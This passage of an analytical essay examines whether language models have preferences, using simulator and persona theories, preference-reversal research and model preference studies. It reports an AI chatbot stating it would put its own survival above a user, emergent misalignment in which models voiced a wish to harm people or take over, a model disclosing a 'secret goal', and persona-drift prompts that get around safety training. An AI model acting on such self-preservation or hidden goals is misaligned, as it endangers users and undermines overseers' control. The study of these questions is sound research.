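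A character's preferences can be undetermined in the same way. The conversation may have established that the speaker is a polite AI without establishing whether it would rather summarise or translate, so different runs can give it different preferences. Shanahan and colleagues think the simulator that produces the characters has no preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

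They apply this to chatbots that talk about survival. Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On their account, it was playing a character with a human instinct for survival, and training text contains many such characters, as well as fictional AIs that attack people to protect themselves. It is unclear whether the character wants to preserve the servers it runs on, only the present conversation, or a saved copy that someone could restart later. Two characters could therefore both say that they want to survive and still make opposite choices about a shutdown that leaves the saved copy intact. A chatbot that can send emails or move money could still harm people by acting on such a wish, even if it is only playing a part.

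Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which have had no post-training. They thought the effect of post-training was unclear, and that with it the distinction between the simulator and its characters might begin to break down. This is a serious limitation because almost everyone who uses a chatbot today uses a post-trained model.

### Whether a character can have preferences at all

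Philosophers disagree about whether there is anyone in these conversations to have the preferences. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, describe what they call illusionism, the view that characters are only projections in the user's mind and have no beliefs or desires, and name Jonathan Birch as a defender. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, thinks we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", each tied to the memory of a particular conversation rather than to the model or the hardware. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent.

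A researcher can leave much of this dispute open. Hamlet never existed, but readers can still explain what he does by what he wants. Describing a character as cautious is likewise useful if it helps predict what a model writes next, whether or not the character has a mind. An interpretationist would go further and credit the character with real desires. Illusionism matters more to someone who wants to know whether frustrating a preference could harm anyone.

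### The persona selection model

By 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were using a version of the simulator view to understand their own models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the idea to janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others. They hold that a model learns in pretraining to play a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that replies to the user.

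They describe post-training as a kind of statistical inference about what the Assistant is like. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response. It adds weight to every version of the Assistant that would have been likely to respond that way, and takes weight from the rest:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona would give the response.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the Assistants a model might play are malicious, and a malicious one is 20 times as likely as the others to insert a security hole into a user's code. A single training example containing such a hole would then raise the malicious share to about 2%.

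Marks and colleagues use this view to explain emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who writes insecure code unasked may well be malicious. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, in which case writing it is helpful. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states.

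The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory would also have fit if the training had produced a sloppy but friendly Assistant. The effect of asking for the insecure code is more convincing, because the response is the same in both cases and only what it implies about the speaker changes. The bird names are also hard to explain another way, since few people outside the nineteenth century have used them.

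Marks and colleagues also draw on what models say about themselves. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, the model continued that its goal was making paperclips. An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. More likely, the prompt implied an AI with a secret, and the model supplied the most familiar one. Leading questions could distort other stated preferences in the same way. Evidence from inside models also supports the theory, because they represent the Assistant in much the same way as they represent other characters.

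Some behaviour fits this view less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model failed to combine two traits of the Assistant it was playing, knowing arithmetic and tending to answer "no" to simple questions. This may be right, but it could explain almost any mismatch between a model's words and its choices. Experiments on consistency can test the theory only if its defenders say in advance which mismatches would count against it.

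### Whether anything besides the persona has goals

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary, expresses confidence that the theory describes an important part of how AI assistants behave, but raises two doubts. Post-training might give a model goals that belong to none of its personas. The theory may also become less accurate as developers do more post-training, because the personas come from pretraining. Developers already did post-training on a much larger scale in 2025.

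Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the opposite picture, which is popular online, the model is a shoggoth, an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and plays it only to further its own aims. There are also less dramatic ways for a model to have goals that its personas lack. If a company trained a chatbot to keep people talking, the model might learn to switch to a new persona whenever the user seemed bored. Over many conversations, it would behave as though it wanted attention, even if none of its personas did.

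One of their experiments tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect only what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice, which offered Claude one of two tasks depending on a coin toss and broke off just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task Claude usually chooses, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply, which it avoids. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It leaned the same way across fifty versions of the test, whereas the pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

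So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The model itself may have come to share those preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The Assistant's traits may also carry over to every character the model plays. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows which explanation is correct. Training against harmful text alone might explain the example with the poisoned water, so it would help to repeat the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model reliably prefers.

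### Why statements and choices might diverge by default

The simulator view gives a simple reason to expect a model's statements and choices to disagree. A questionnaire about values and a long task with files and software tools are very different texts, and different texts may call up different characters with different preferences. If so, one character fills in the questionnaire and another does the task. They can disagree just as two people can, without either of them lying or being weak-willed.

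There is good evidence that personas can differ in what they want. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for one model's default Assistant and for fifteen personas, and some of them had measurably different preferences. But each of the fifteen came from a paragraph of instructions, and a questionnaire contains no such instructions. The argument holds only if an ordinary change of task also changes the character.

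If post-training leaves the Assistant only loosely defined, the model may play noticeably different characters in different contexts. The essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* suggests one cause. The people who rate a model's answers disagree with each other, and even one person's ratings vary from day to day, so the model gets mixed signals about what the Assistant is like. Models can also drift away from the Assistant within a conversation, and Anthropic's *assistant axis* discusses prompts that exploit this to get around safety training.

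A small example shows how large the effect on a measured gap could be. Imagine a model with two personas. Persona A is honest 95% of the time, both when it answers a researcher's questions and when it carries out a task. Persona B is honest 20% of the time in both settings, so neither persona has any gap between words and deeds. Suppose A is active in 90% of interviews but only 40% of agentic tasks. Then

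honest answers = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

honest acts = 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%.

A researcher who saw only these totals would report a gap of 37.5 percentage points and might conclude that the model is hypocritical. The gap is the product of two differences. A is active 50 points more often in interviews than in tasks, and it is 75 points more honest than B (0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375). The gap would disappear if the personas were equally honest, or if each were as common in interviews as in tasks.

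A single character that talks better than it acts could produce the same totals. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher could ask ten questions in each interview. If one character answers each question honestly 87.5% of the time, most interviews will contain at least eight honest answers. If there are two personas, about nine interviews in ten will come from one that usually gives nine or ten honest answers, and the rest will come from one that gives only about two. A single character would almost never give so few. This test works only if the same persona stays active throughout an interview.

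Mixing personas can also make orderly preferences look incoherent. Suppose a model is equally likely to adopt any of three personas when it chooses between two of the tasks A, B and C. Each persona's ranking is transitive, which means that if it prefers one task to a second, and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. The table shows each persona's choice from every pair.

| Persona's ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
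|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| Model's most common choice | A (2 in 3) | B (2 in 3) | C (2 in 3) |

The model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, although none of its personas has circular preferences. The same pattern can occur in voting, where it is called Condorcet's paradox. At a temperature of zero, if the prompt left the persona open, the model would make these same three choices every time, as if it had one fixed but irrational set of preferences.

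A consistent overall ranking doesn't show that there is only one persona either. If the persona that ranks the tasks A, B, C appeared 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the model would pick A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. Its most common choices would form a consistent ranking, even though it plays a persona with a different ranking in 40% of conversations. The mixture is still detectable from the exact percentages, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, scores that produce the two 80% figures imply that the model should pick A over C 94% of the time rather than 60%.

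### If post-training fixes one Assistant

The argument for divergence assumes that the character changes with the text, and developers use post-training partly to prevent this. Alexander writes that a model trained in this way "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. If he is right, the same Assistant fills in the questionnaire and does the task. In the example with two personas, A would always be active in both settings, so the gap would be zero. The simulator view can therefore predict consistency as easily as divergence.

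Marks and colleagues take a position between these. They think post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and that the conversation affects which of them the model plays. How much the model's statements and choices diverge then depends on how wide that range is and how strongly the conversation narrows it. Their theory doesn't specify either.

Even a single, perfectly stable character can fail to do what it says. People often do this, so a model that faithfully plays a human-like Assistant should show a gap between its statements and its choices about as large as the gap in people. The size might differ somewhat because the model learned about people from what they wrote. Most broken resolutions never get written down, which would make the characters in its training text more consistent than real people, though the many hypocrites in fiction would make them less so.

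A single character may also contradict itself on purpose. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. He lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. His statements conflict, but he wants the highest price from both buyers. A researcher who measured how consistent his statements were would learn very little about how stable his preferences were.

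### What each version of the view predicts

If the character varies with the context, the gap between the model's stated values and its choices should shrink when the researcher holds the context fixed, for example by asking about the model's values partway through the task. When a prompt assigns a new persona, stated values and choices should change together. The upgrade study by Migliarini and colleagues fits this version, since most of the models often favoured whichever system they were playing. But the study did not measure what each character said it valued, so it did not test whether stated values change along with choices.

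If post-training has fixed a single Assistant character, its statements should predict its choices about as well in unfamiliar settings as in familiar ones. Some mismatches would remain, but most should resemble those we see in people, such as promising more effort than they deliver. If a large gap between its statements and choices appeared whenever the model moved from answering questions to using tools, that would count against this version of the view.

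If a model had goals that belonged to no persona, its choices would lean the same way whichever character it was playing, perhaps even in text written in the user's voice. This pattern would not be conclusive, because traits that leak from one persona into others could also produce it. Asking the model about such a goal would help little, because the persona that answers would not have the goal and could sincerely deny it. Holding the persona fixed would then not reduce the gap between the preferences the model states and those its choices suggest.

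## The view that the question constructs the preference

Both views so far assume that a preference, whether the model's or a character's, exists before the researcher asks about it. Another possibility is that a person or model often has no preference until asked, and forms one while answering. The way the question is asked then shapes the preference. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. They arrived at the idea by studying people who answered carefully and still contradicted themselves.

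### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same:

safe bet = 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

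long shot = 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

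Lichtenstein and Slovic think this happens because people choose and price in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A near-certain $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a one-in-three chance of $16 needs a lot. The students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average payoff and the long shots $3.56 above it, which for this pair would mean about $3.88 and $7.50. When people choose, they have no such starting point and can compare the two bets' odds directly. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. The relative size of the long shot's prize affected people's prices but not their choices, while the amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

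Carelessness alone cannot explain the results. Suppose each student has one true ranking of the two bets, and sometimes makes a mistake when choosing between them or pricing them. The answers in the first experiment divided as follows.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and slips are equally likely whichever bet the student prefers, these figures imply that

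p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456) ≈ 0.29.

But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no value of p and no rate of slips could have produced the table.

In a third experiment, 14 students went through three rounds of choosing between similar bets and pricing them, then played for real money. Eleven still reversed at least once. One, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet every time but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the trader could start again. When the researchers pointed out these inconsistencies to the eleven, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this trick. Two refused, insisting that all their answers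 reflected how they felt. The nine who changed an answer may have recognised a mistake, but they may also have given in to an interviewer who was pressing them increasingly hard.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals, at least as it applied to economics, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference*, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including the worry that people behave oddly around psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes and put the money on the desk in front of people, and still found reversals.

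In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) looked for the source of the conflict between choices and prices. They asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, say $5, that lay between the person's prices for the two bets. If someone chose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe bet, their choices would be circular. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, the choices formed a consistent ranking and conflicted only with the prices, usually because people had priced the long shot at more than $5 but took the $5 when offered it. A researcher who tested only whether the choices were consistent would have missed these reversals. The same could happen with a language model whose utility is fitted only to its choices.

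### Preferences built while answering

Slovic quotes a baseball joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to explain the disagreement. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research on reversals best fits the third umpire's view. On this view, people have no master list of preferences to read from, so they build an answer on the spot, using whatever strategy suits the task. Slovic draws this idea partly from Payne, Bettman and Johnson's *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992). People might start from one number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common.

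In one of Slovic's examples that doesn't involve gambling, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in whatever number would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People who are choosing can go by the more important feature, which is also easy to justify, while people filling in a figure must decide how much money a life is worth. It is hard to say which group gave its true preference.

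Slovic applies this account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and changes to the environment. People can still have some preferences before being asked, as someone who hates coffee does. But researchers often ask language models about large and unfamiliar outcomes, where people are most likely to construct their answers.

### How a forced choice produces a ranking

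A student who can't decide between two bets can hesitate or refuse to answer. But if a researcher accepts only "A" or "B" from a language model, every question produces one or the other. A single answer of "A" doesn't show whether the model prefers A, is indifferent, or knows nothing about the options, as when a researcher asks it to choose between two charities with invented names.

Asking more questions would separate these cases if an indifferent or ignorant model answered at random, because its fitted scores would then be about equal. But people who are indifferent don't always choose at random. In research Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, then chose between them in a later session. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature, such as the baseball player with the higher batting average rather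 than the one with more home runs.

A language model could do something similar with options it has no information about. Suppose it always picks the charity whose name comes first in the alphabet. With a hundred charities, all 4,950 pairwise choices would fit a single ranking, and a utility function fitted to some of them would predict most of the others. The same would happen with any rule that scores each option and picks the higher score, even if the score is only the length of the name. A good fit therefore shows that the choices depend on something about each option, but not whether the model has any preference between the charities, let alone one that existed before the researcher asked.

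Some researchers let a model decline to choose, which helps if the model recognises that it has no preference. People often don't recognise when they have no preference. In the first experiment on bets, 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight". Students who chose the safe bet gave their preference about the same strength rating whether they later reversed it (3.10 on a scale from 1 to 4) or not (3.06).

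### Why more questions do not always help

A researcher can reduce random variation in a model's answers by asking more often, but repetition doesn't remove systematic effects of the question itself. Suppose a model picks summarising over translating 80% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. A researcher who uses both equally often will find that it picks summarising 60% of the time and conclude that it slightly prefers summarising. A thousand answers would make that figure accurate to within about three percentage points, although the model doesn't pick summarising 60% of the time under either wording.

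The figure also depends on how the researcher mixes the wordings. If three-quarters of the questions used the first wording, the result would be 70%, and if only a quarter did, it would be 50%. With the second wording alone, the model would seem to prefer translating. The Bradley–Terry formula treats all this variation as chance, so the researcher has to check each wording separately before fitting one set of scores to all of them. She could also use Lichtenstein and Slovic's test and ask the model both to choose between options and to price them. If nearly all the model's contradictions ran in one direction, the kind of slips Lichtenstein and Slovic considered would be a poor explanation.

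The diagnosis experiment by Yamin and colleagues may be an example of systematic dependence, because the costs that best fitted the models' decisions changed with the prompt. A researcher who had used only one of the two prompts would not have noticed this change.

### Whether preferences settle with experience

Economists knew about reversals but kept the theory of rational choice. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott admits that the theory can fail direct tests, but says that economists retain it because no alternative accomplishes as much. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought their refusal to take reversals seriously was dogmatic. Plott's defence is stronger for markets than for language models. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he explains that economists study individuals mainly to understand groups, such as markets and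 committees. A theory can predict prices well even if it is wrong about many of the buyers, because errors about different buyers can cancel out, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what one model prefers.

Plott's other reply is the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that inexperienced people may answer inconsistently, but practice and feedback bring out what they really prefer. There is some evidence for this. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team was James Cox and Grether, whose study *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996) compared decisions inside and outside markets. Collins and James (2015) are more cautious, saying that reversals became less common in that study.

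These results don't show that people discovered preferences they already had. Someone who loses money whenever her answers conflict has a reason to make them agree, and almost any consistent ranking would prevent the losses. The evidence for discovery would be stronger if the same people learned through different procedures and still arrived at the same ranking.

A language model that starts each conversation afresh has little chance to learn in this way, because it loses whatever it learned in one conversation unless someone saves it and adds it to the next prompt. If a researcher gave it many choices with feedback in a single conversation, its answers might become consistent, but it might simply be copying its earlier answers, which are still in the text. To check, the researcher could repeat the exercise in many separate conversations. Most of them should produce the same ranking if the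 model had a preference to discover, but the rankings could differ if it were constructing a preference each time.

The feedback in post-training mostly concerns which answers developers want. It therefore differs from the experience of a shopper who buys the wrong fruit and finds out that she doesn't like it, though someone might still count post-training as experience because its effects last. Developers could also train a model to be consistent, as Andrews suggests. The model would then pass more tests of rationality, but this would not show that it had the resulting preferences before the training.

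### Trusting only choices that hold across frames

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept that people's choices conflict and try to keep what is consistent in them. Their rule, roughly, ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. A frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect the judgment of someone deciding on the person's behalf, such as the order of the options, the default or the time of the choice. If a person picks x in one frame and y in another, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

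The resulting ranking can have gaps but cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. A person who had to choose one of the three would break the rule whichever they chose. This proof assumes that the chooser faces larger sets of options as well as pairs, so a researcher who offers a language model only pairs could still find a cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule suits a model that starts each conversation afresh, because the rule requires no learning. In one respect it is easier to apply to a model than to a person, since a researcher can ask a model the same question in a thousand frames without any answer influencing the next, whereas a person would remember earlier answers. But "never" is too strict for a model that answers by chance, because it will occasionally pick almost anything. The researcher might instead require the model to choose x at least 95% of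 the time in every frame.

A harder problem is deciding which frames to include. Each new frame can remove a pair from the ranking but never add one. If every pair had a 95% chance of surviving each frame, independently, about 1,770 of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred options would survive twenty frames, and about 30 would survive a hundred. Strong preferences should survive more often, because a pair that survives one frame would be more likely to survive the next. But a researcher could still eliminate every pair with prompts such as "always choose the second option". Bernheim and Rangel warn that if one theory covered every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might make choices almost useless as a guide. They suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser.

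It is often unclear which prompts merely frame a language model's choice. If a prompt tells the model to pick the second option, the choice obviously should not count as evidence of a preference. A system prompt that makes the model a cautious accountant is harder to classify, because it may be a frame or may bring in a different character with its own preferences. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car is still red when another person chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The length of a task also passes this test, but the test does not clearly classify the accountant's role.

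Bernheim and Rangel also ask a narrower question than researchers usually ask about models. They want to use choices to judge what is good for someone, without claiming anything about the person's underlying aims. The model that picks charities alphabetically could satisfy their rule in every frame that kept the names the same. Choices that hold across frames are good evidence that the wording did not construct the preference, but they are not enough to show what the model values.

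Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, propose that researchers stop searching for a preexisting preference. They compare measurement to architecture rather than archaeology, and want a "building code" for constructing preferences well, one that takes into account whether the purpose is design or prediction. This suggests that a researcher who wants to predict what a model will do at work should present the choice in the form the model will encounter there, because an abstract questionnaire may construct a different preference.

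### What constructed preferences would look like in a model

If questions construct a model's preferences, its statements should match its choices when the questions that elicit them are alike, and less well as those questions become less alike. Some mismatch should remain even when the persona is held fixed, because the same Assistant could choose one task and put a higher value on another, as the students did with the bets. Experiments that change a model's context test this view only if they also separate the effect of the question's form from the effect of the persona answering it.

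Researchers should also be able to predict the direction of the gap. In one study that Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, presumably because people naming a price in dollars give more weight to a prize that is also in dollars. A model might likewise give more weight to money when it names a price than when it chooses. The question should affect choices much less when the options are familiar or when one is better in every way.

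If the question constructs the preference, a model's choices should depend on what it was asked earlier. A model that has just said it values honesty can base its next choice on that statement, which is still in its context. Its statements and choices should therefore agree more often within one conversation than across two separate ones. If the model already had the preference and was only reporting it, splitting the conversation should make little difference.

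## Whether the choices fit a single ranking

A chooser with settled preferences should make consistent choices. Researchers have tested language models with budgets like the fruit shopper's, with pairs of imagined outcomes, and with tasks that the model then has to do. These tests matter most for the view that a stable pattern of choice is a preference, because on that view a model without such a pattern has no preferences. If models pass, the other two views could also be true, since a character can have a ranking and a model could build the same ranking afresh each time someone asks.

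### Budgets and moral questionnaires

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods: two risky investments; money today and money in a month; money for the chooser and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Depending on the pair, between 81 and 95 of the 100 repetitions contained no violation of GARP, and the average CCEI was at least 0.997. Americans who did the same tasks had average CCEIs between 0.963 and 0.985.

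Luck cannot explain this consistency. Someone choosing at random over two days of fruit shopping would violate GARP only one time in nine, but when Chen and colleagues simulated people who picked at random along each of the 25 budget lines, 99.9% of them violated it.

Someone who follows a simple rule can pass a test that has high power against random choosers. A shopper who always spends half her budget on each good, whatever the goods are, will never violate GARP, because her split maximises a well-behaved utility function (the square root of the product of the two quantities). GPT-3.5 may have followed a rule only slightly more elaborate. Chen and colleagues summarised its choices with two measures: the weight on one good relative to the other, and how readily the chooser switches to whichever is cheaper. Across the four settings, the weight stayed between 0.501 and 0.512 and the switching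 measure between 0.466 and 0.520. Both varied far more across settings for people. Anyone who divided the points in proportion to the two exchange rates printed in the prompt would score 0.5 on both measures every time. If a point bought three units of meat or one of tomatoes, for example, they would put 75 points on meat. The model's choices were very consistent, but they are weak evidence of whether it cares more for meat than tomatoes, or for itself than a stranger.

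GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", leaving the budgets unchanged, the average CCEI fell to 0.698 for sharing money with a stranger and to about 0.9 in the other settings. When the model had to choose from a list of 11 divisions instead of naming its own, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. These changes also made people less consistent, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar format the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as those describing an even split. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

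In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied the method to moral questions. He asked 39 models to rate, from 0 to 5, how far they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In each of 160 further rounds, a model chose one set of answers from a list of 100. The lists worked like budgets because moving one answer in a given direction limited how far the others could move. Seror then compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers who faced the same lists.

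Seven of the 39 models did better than at least 95% of the random choosers. We would expect about two to do this by chance, so some were probably doing more than guessing. But 30 models did not beat even 90% of the random choosers. Several picked the first option in every round, and one Mistral model added that its answer was "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

The lowest CCEI among the seven models that passed was only 0.333. Seror points out that his lists could force a consistent chooser into contradictions, because the 100 options might leave out the answer it preferred. Failing his test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no moral preferences. The fitted preferences of the seven models are not very informative either, because their ideal answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, which is roughly where random choices would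 average out.

### A scale for five hundred outcomes

Budgets only work for goods that a model can divide. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to rank almost anything. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They call these answers stated preferences, but the answers are closer to hypothetical choices, since the model picks between two particular options and neither is carried out.

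Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, or 7%. Their software started with random pairs, fitted rough scores to the outcomes, and then concentrated on outcomes that had similar scores and had not come up often. It put each pair to the model 20 times, ten times in each order. The order matters because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. With both orders, a model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time, so the researchers would count it as indifferent.

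They then fitted Thurstone's formula, which gives every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The variances allow a model to be surer about some outcomes than others. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 4, the model should pick the better outcome 64% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it should do so 99% of the time.

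Mazeika and colleagues tested the scale by using it to predict the model's more common answer on random pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (the correlation was 0.76). Circular preferences were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. A random chooser would produce a cycle about a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are circular.

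A much cruder chooser could get similar scores. For example, it could sort the 500 outcomes into five piles of 100, from dreadful to wonderful, then always pick the outcome from the better pile and toss a coin if both come from the same pile. About 80% of random pairs would come from different piles, so a fitted scale could predict those pairs and half of the rest, or 90% in total. A cycle among three outcomes could occur only if all three came from the same pile, which happens in about 4% of triples. A quarter of those would be circular, or about 1% of all triples.

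GPT-4o probably draws finer distinctions than this, but these averages don't show it because most random pairs are easy. Almost any chooser that understands the descriptions will prefer a fall in global poverty to three hours of translating legal documents. The scale's accuracy in predicting choices between outcomes with similar scores would be more informative.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. They added lotteries to the list, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, a lottery's score should equal the average of its prizes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and the size of the gap. Meeting this condition is harder than avoiding cycles, but a model could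 do it without wanting the money if it had learned from textbooks how to value a gamble.

The most startling results come from comparing sizes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny any such preference when asked outright. To calculate these rates, they fitted a curve for each group showing how the score U rose with the number of lives N:

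U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). Doubling the difference in scores therefore squares the rate, turning 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. A moderate error in the scores, or a curve with slightly the wrong shape, could change the rate greatly, so the direction of the bias is more believable than its size.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

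When a model chooses a parrot over a mug, the choice has no effect. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reported three experiments in which the choice did take effect. The experiments used 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then started the task it had picked.

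In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Three jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, putting words in alphabetical order and writing Roman numerals), and the other three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models might dislike long answers of any kind, so the researchers compared tedious and creative jobs that required the same amount of text. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and the size of the difference was 0.83. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

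Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. But the tedious jobs also had right answers, and the prompt told the models not to show their working. A list of 160 temperatures gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that had learned in training to avoid errors would pick the shorter list even if it had no aversion to tedium. Adding a dull job with no right answer would help separate these explanations.

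For the second experiment, the researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 that they call leisure questions. To make these, they let the models write about anything they liked. The models mostly wrote reflective essays, and another language model labelled 336 of the 400 pieces "contemplative". The researchers then had a language model read such writing and infer a question that might have prompted it.

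Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept and to fix a problem. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. Wang and colleagues report the strength of these preferences in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. The favourite category typically led the least favourite by more than 600 points, which means winning about 97% of the time or more.

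The preference for leisure is hard to interpret. One leisure question, on what is so special about fungi, could equally count as a request to explain a concept. Leisure was also the only category for which a language model wrote the questions, so models may prefer the wording rather than the subject. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the question-writing model to imitate the casual style of real Quora users, but they did not add machine-written questions on ordinary subjects to the main comparison to test whether the instruction had worked.

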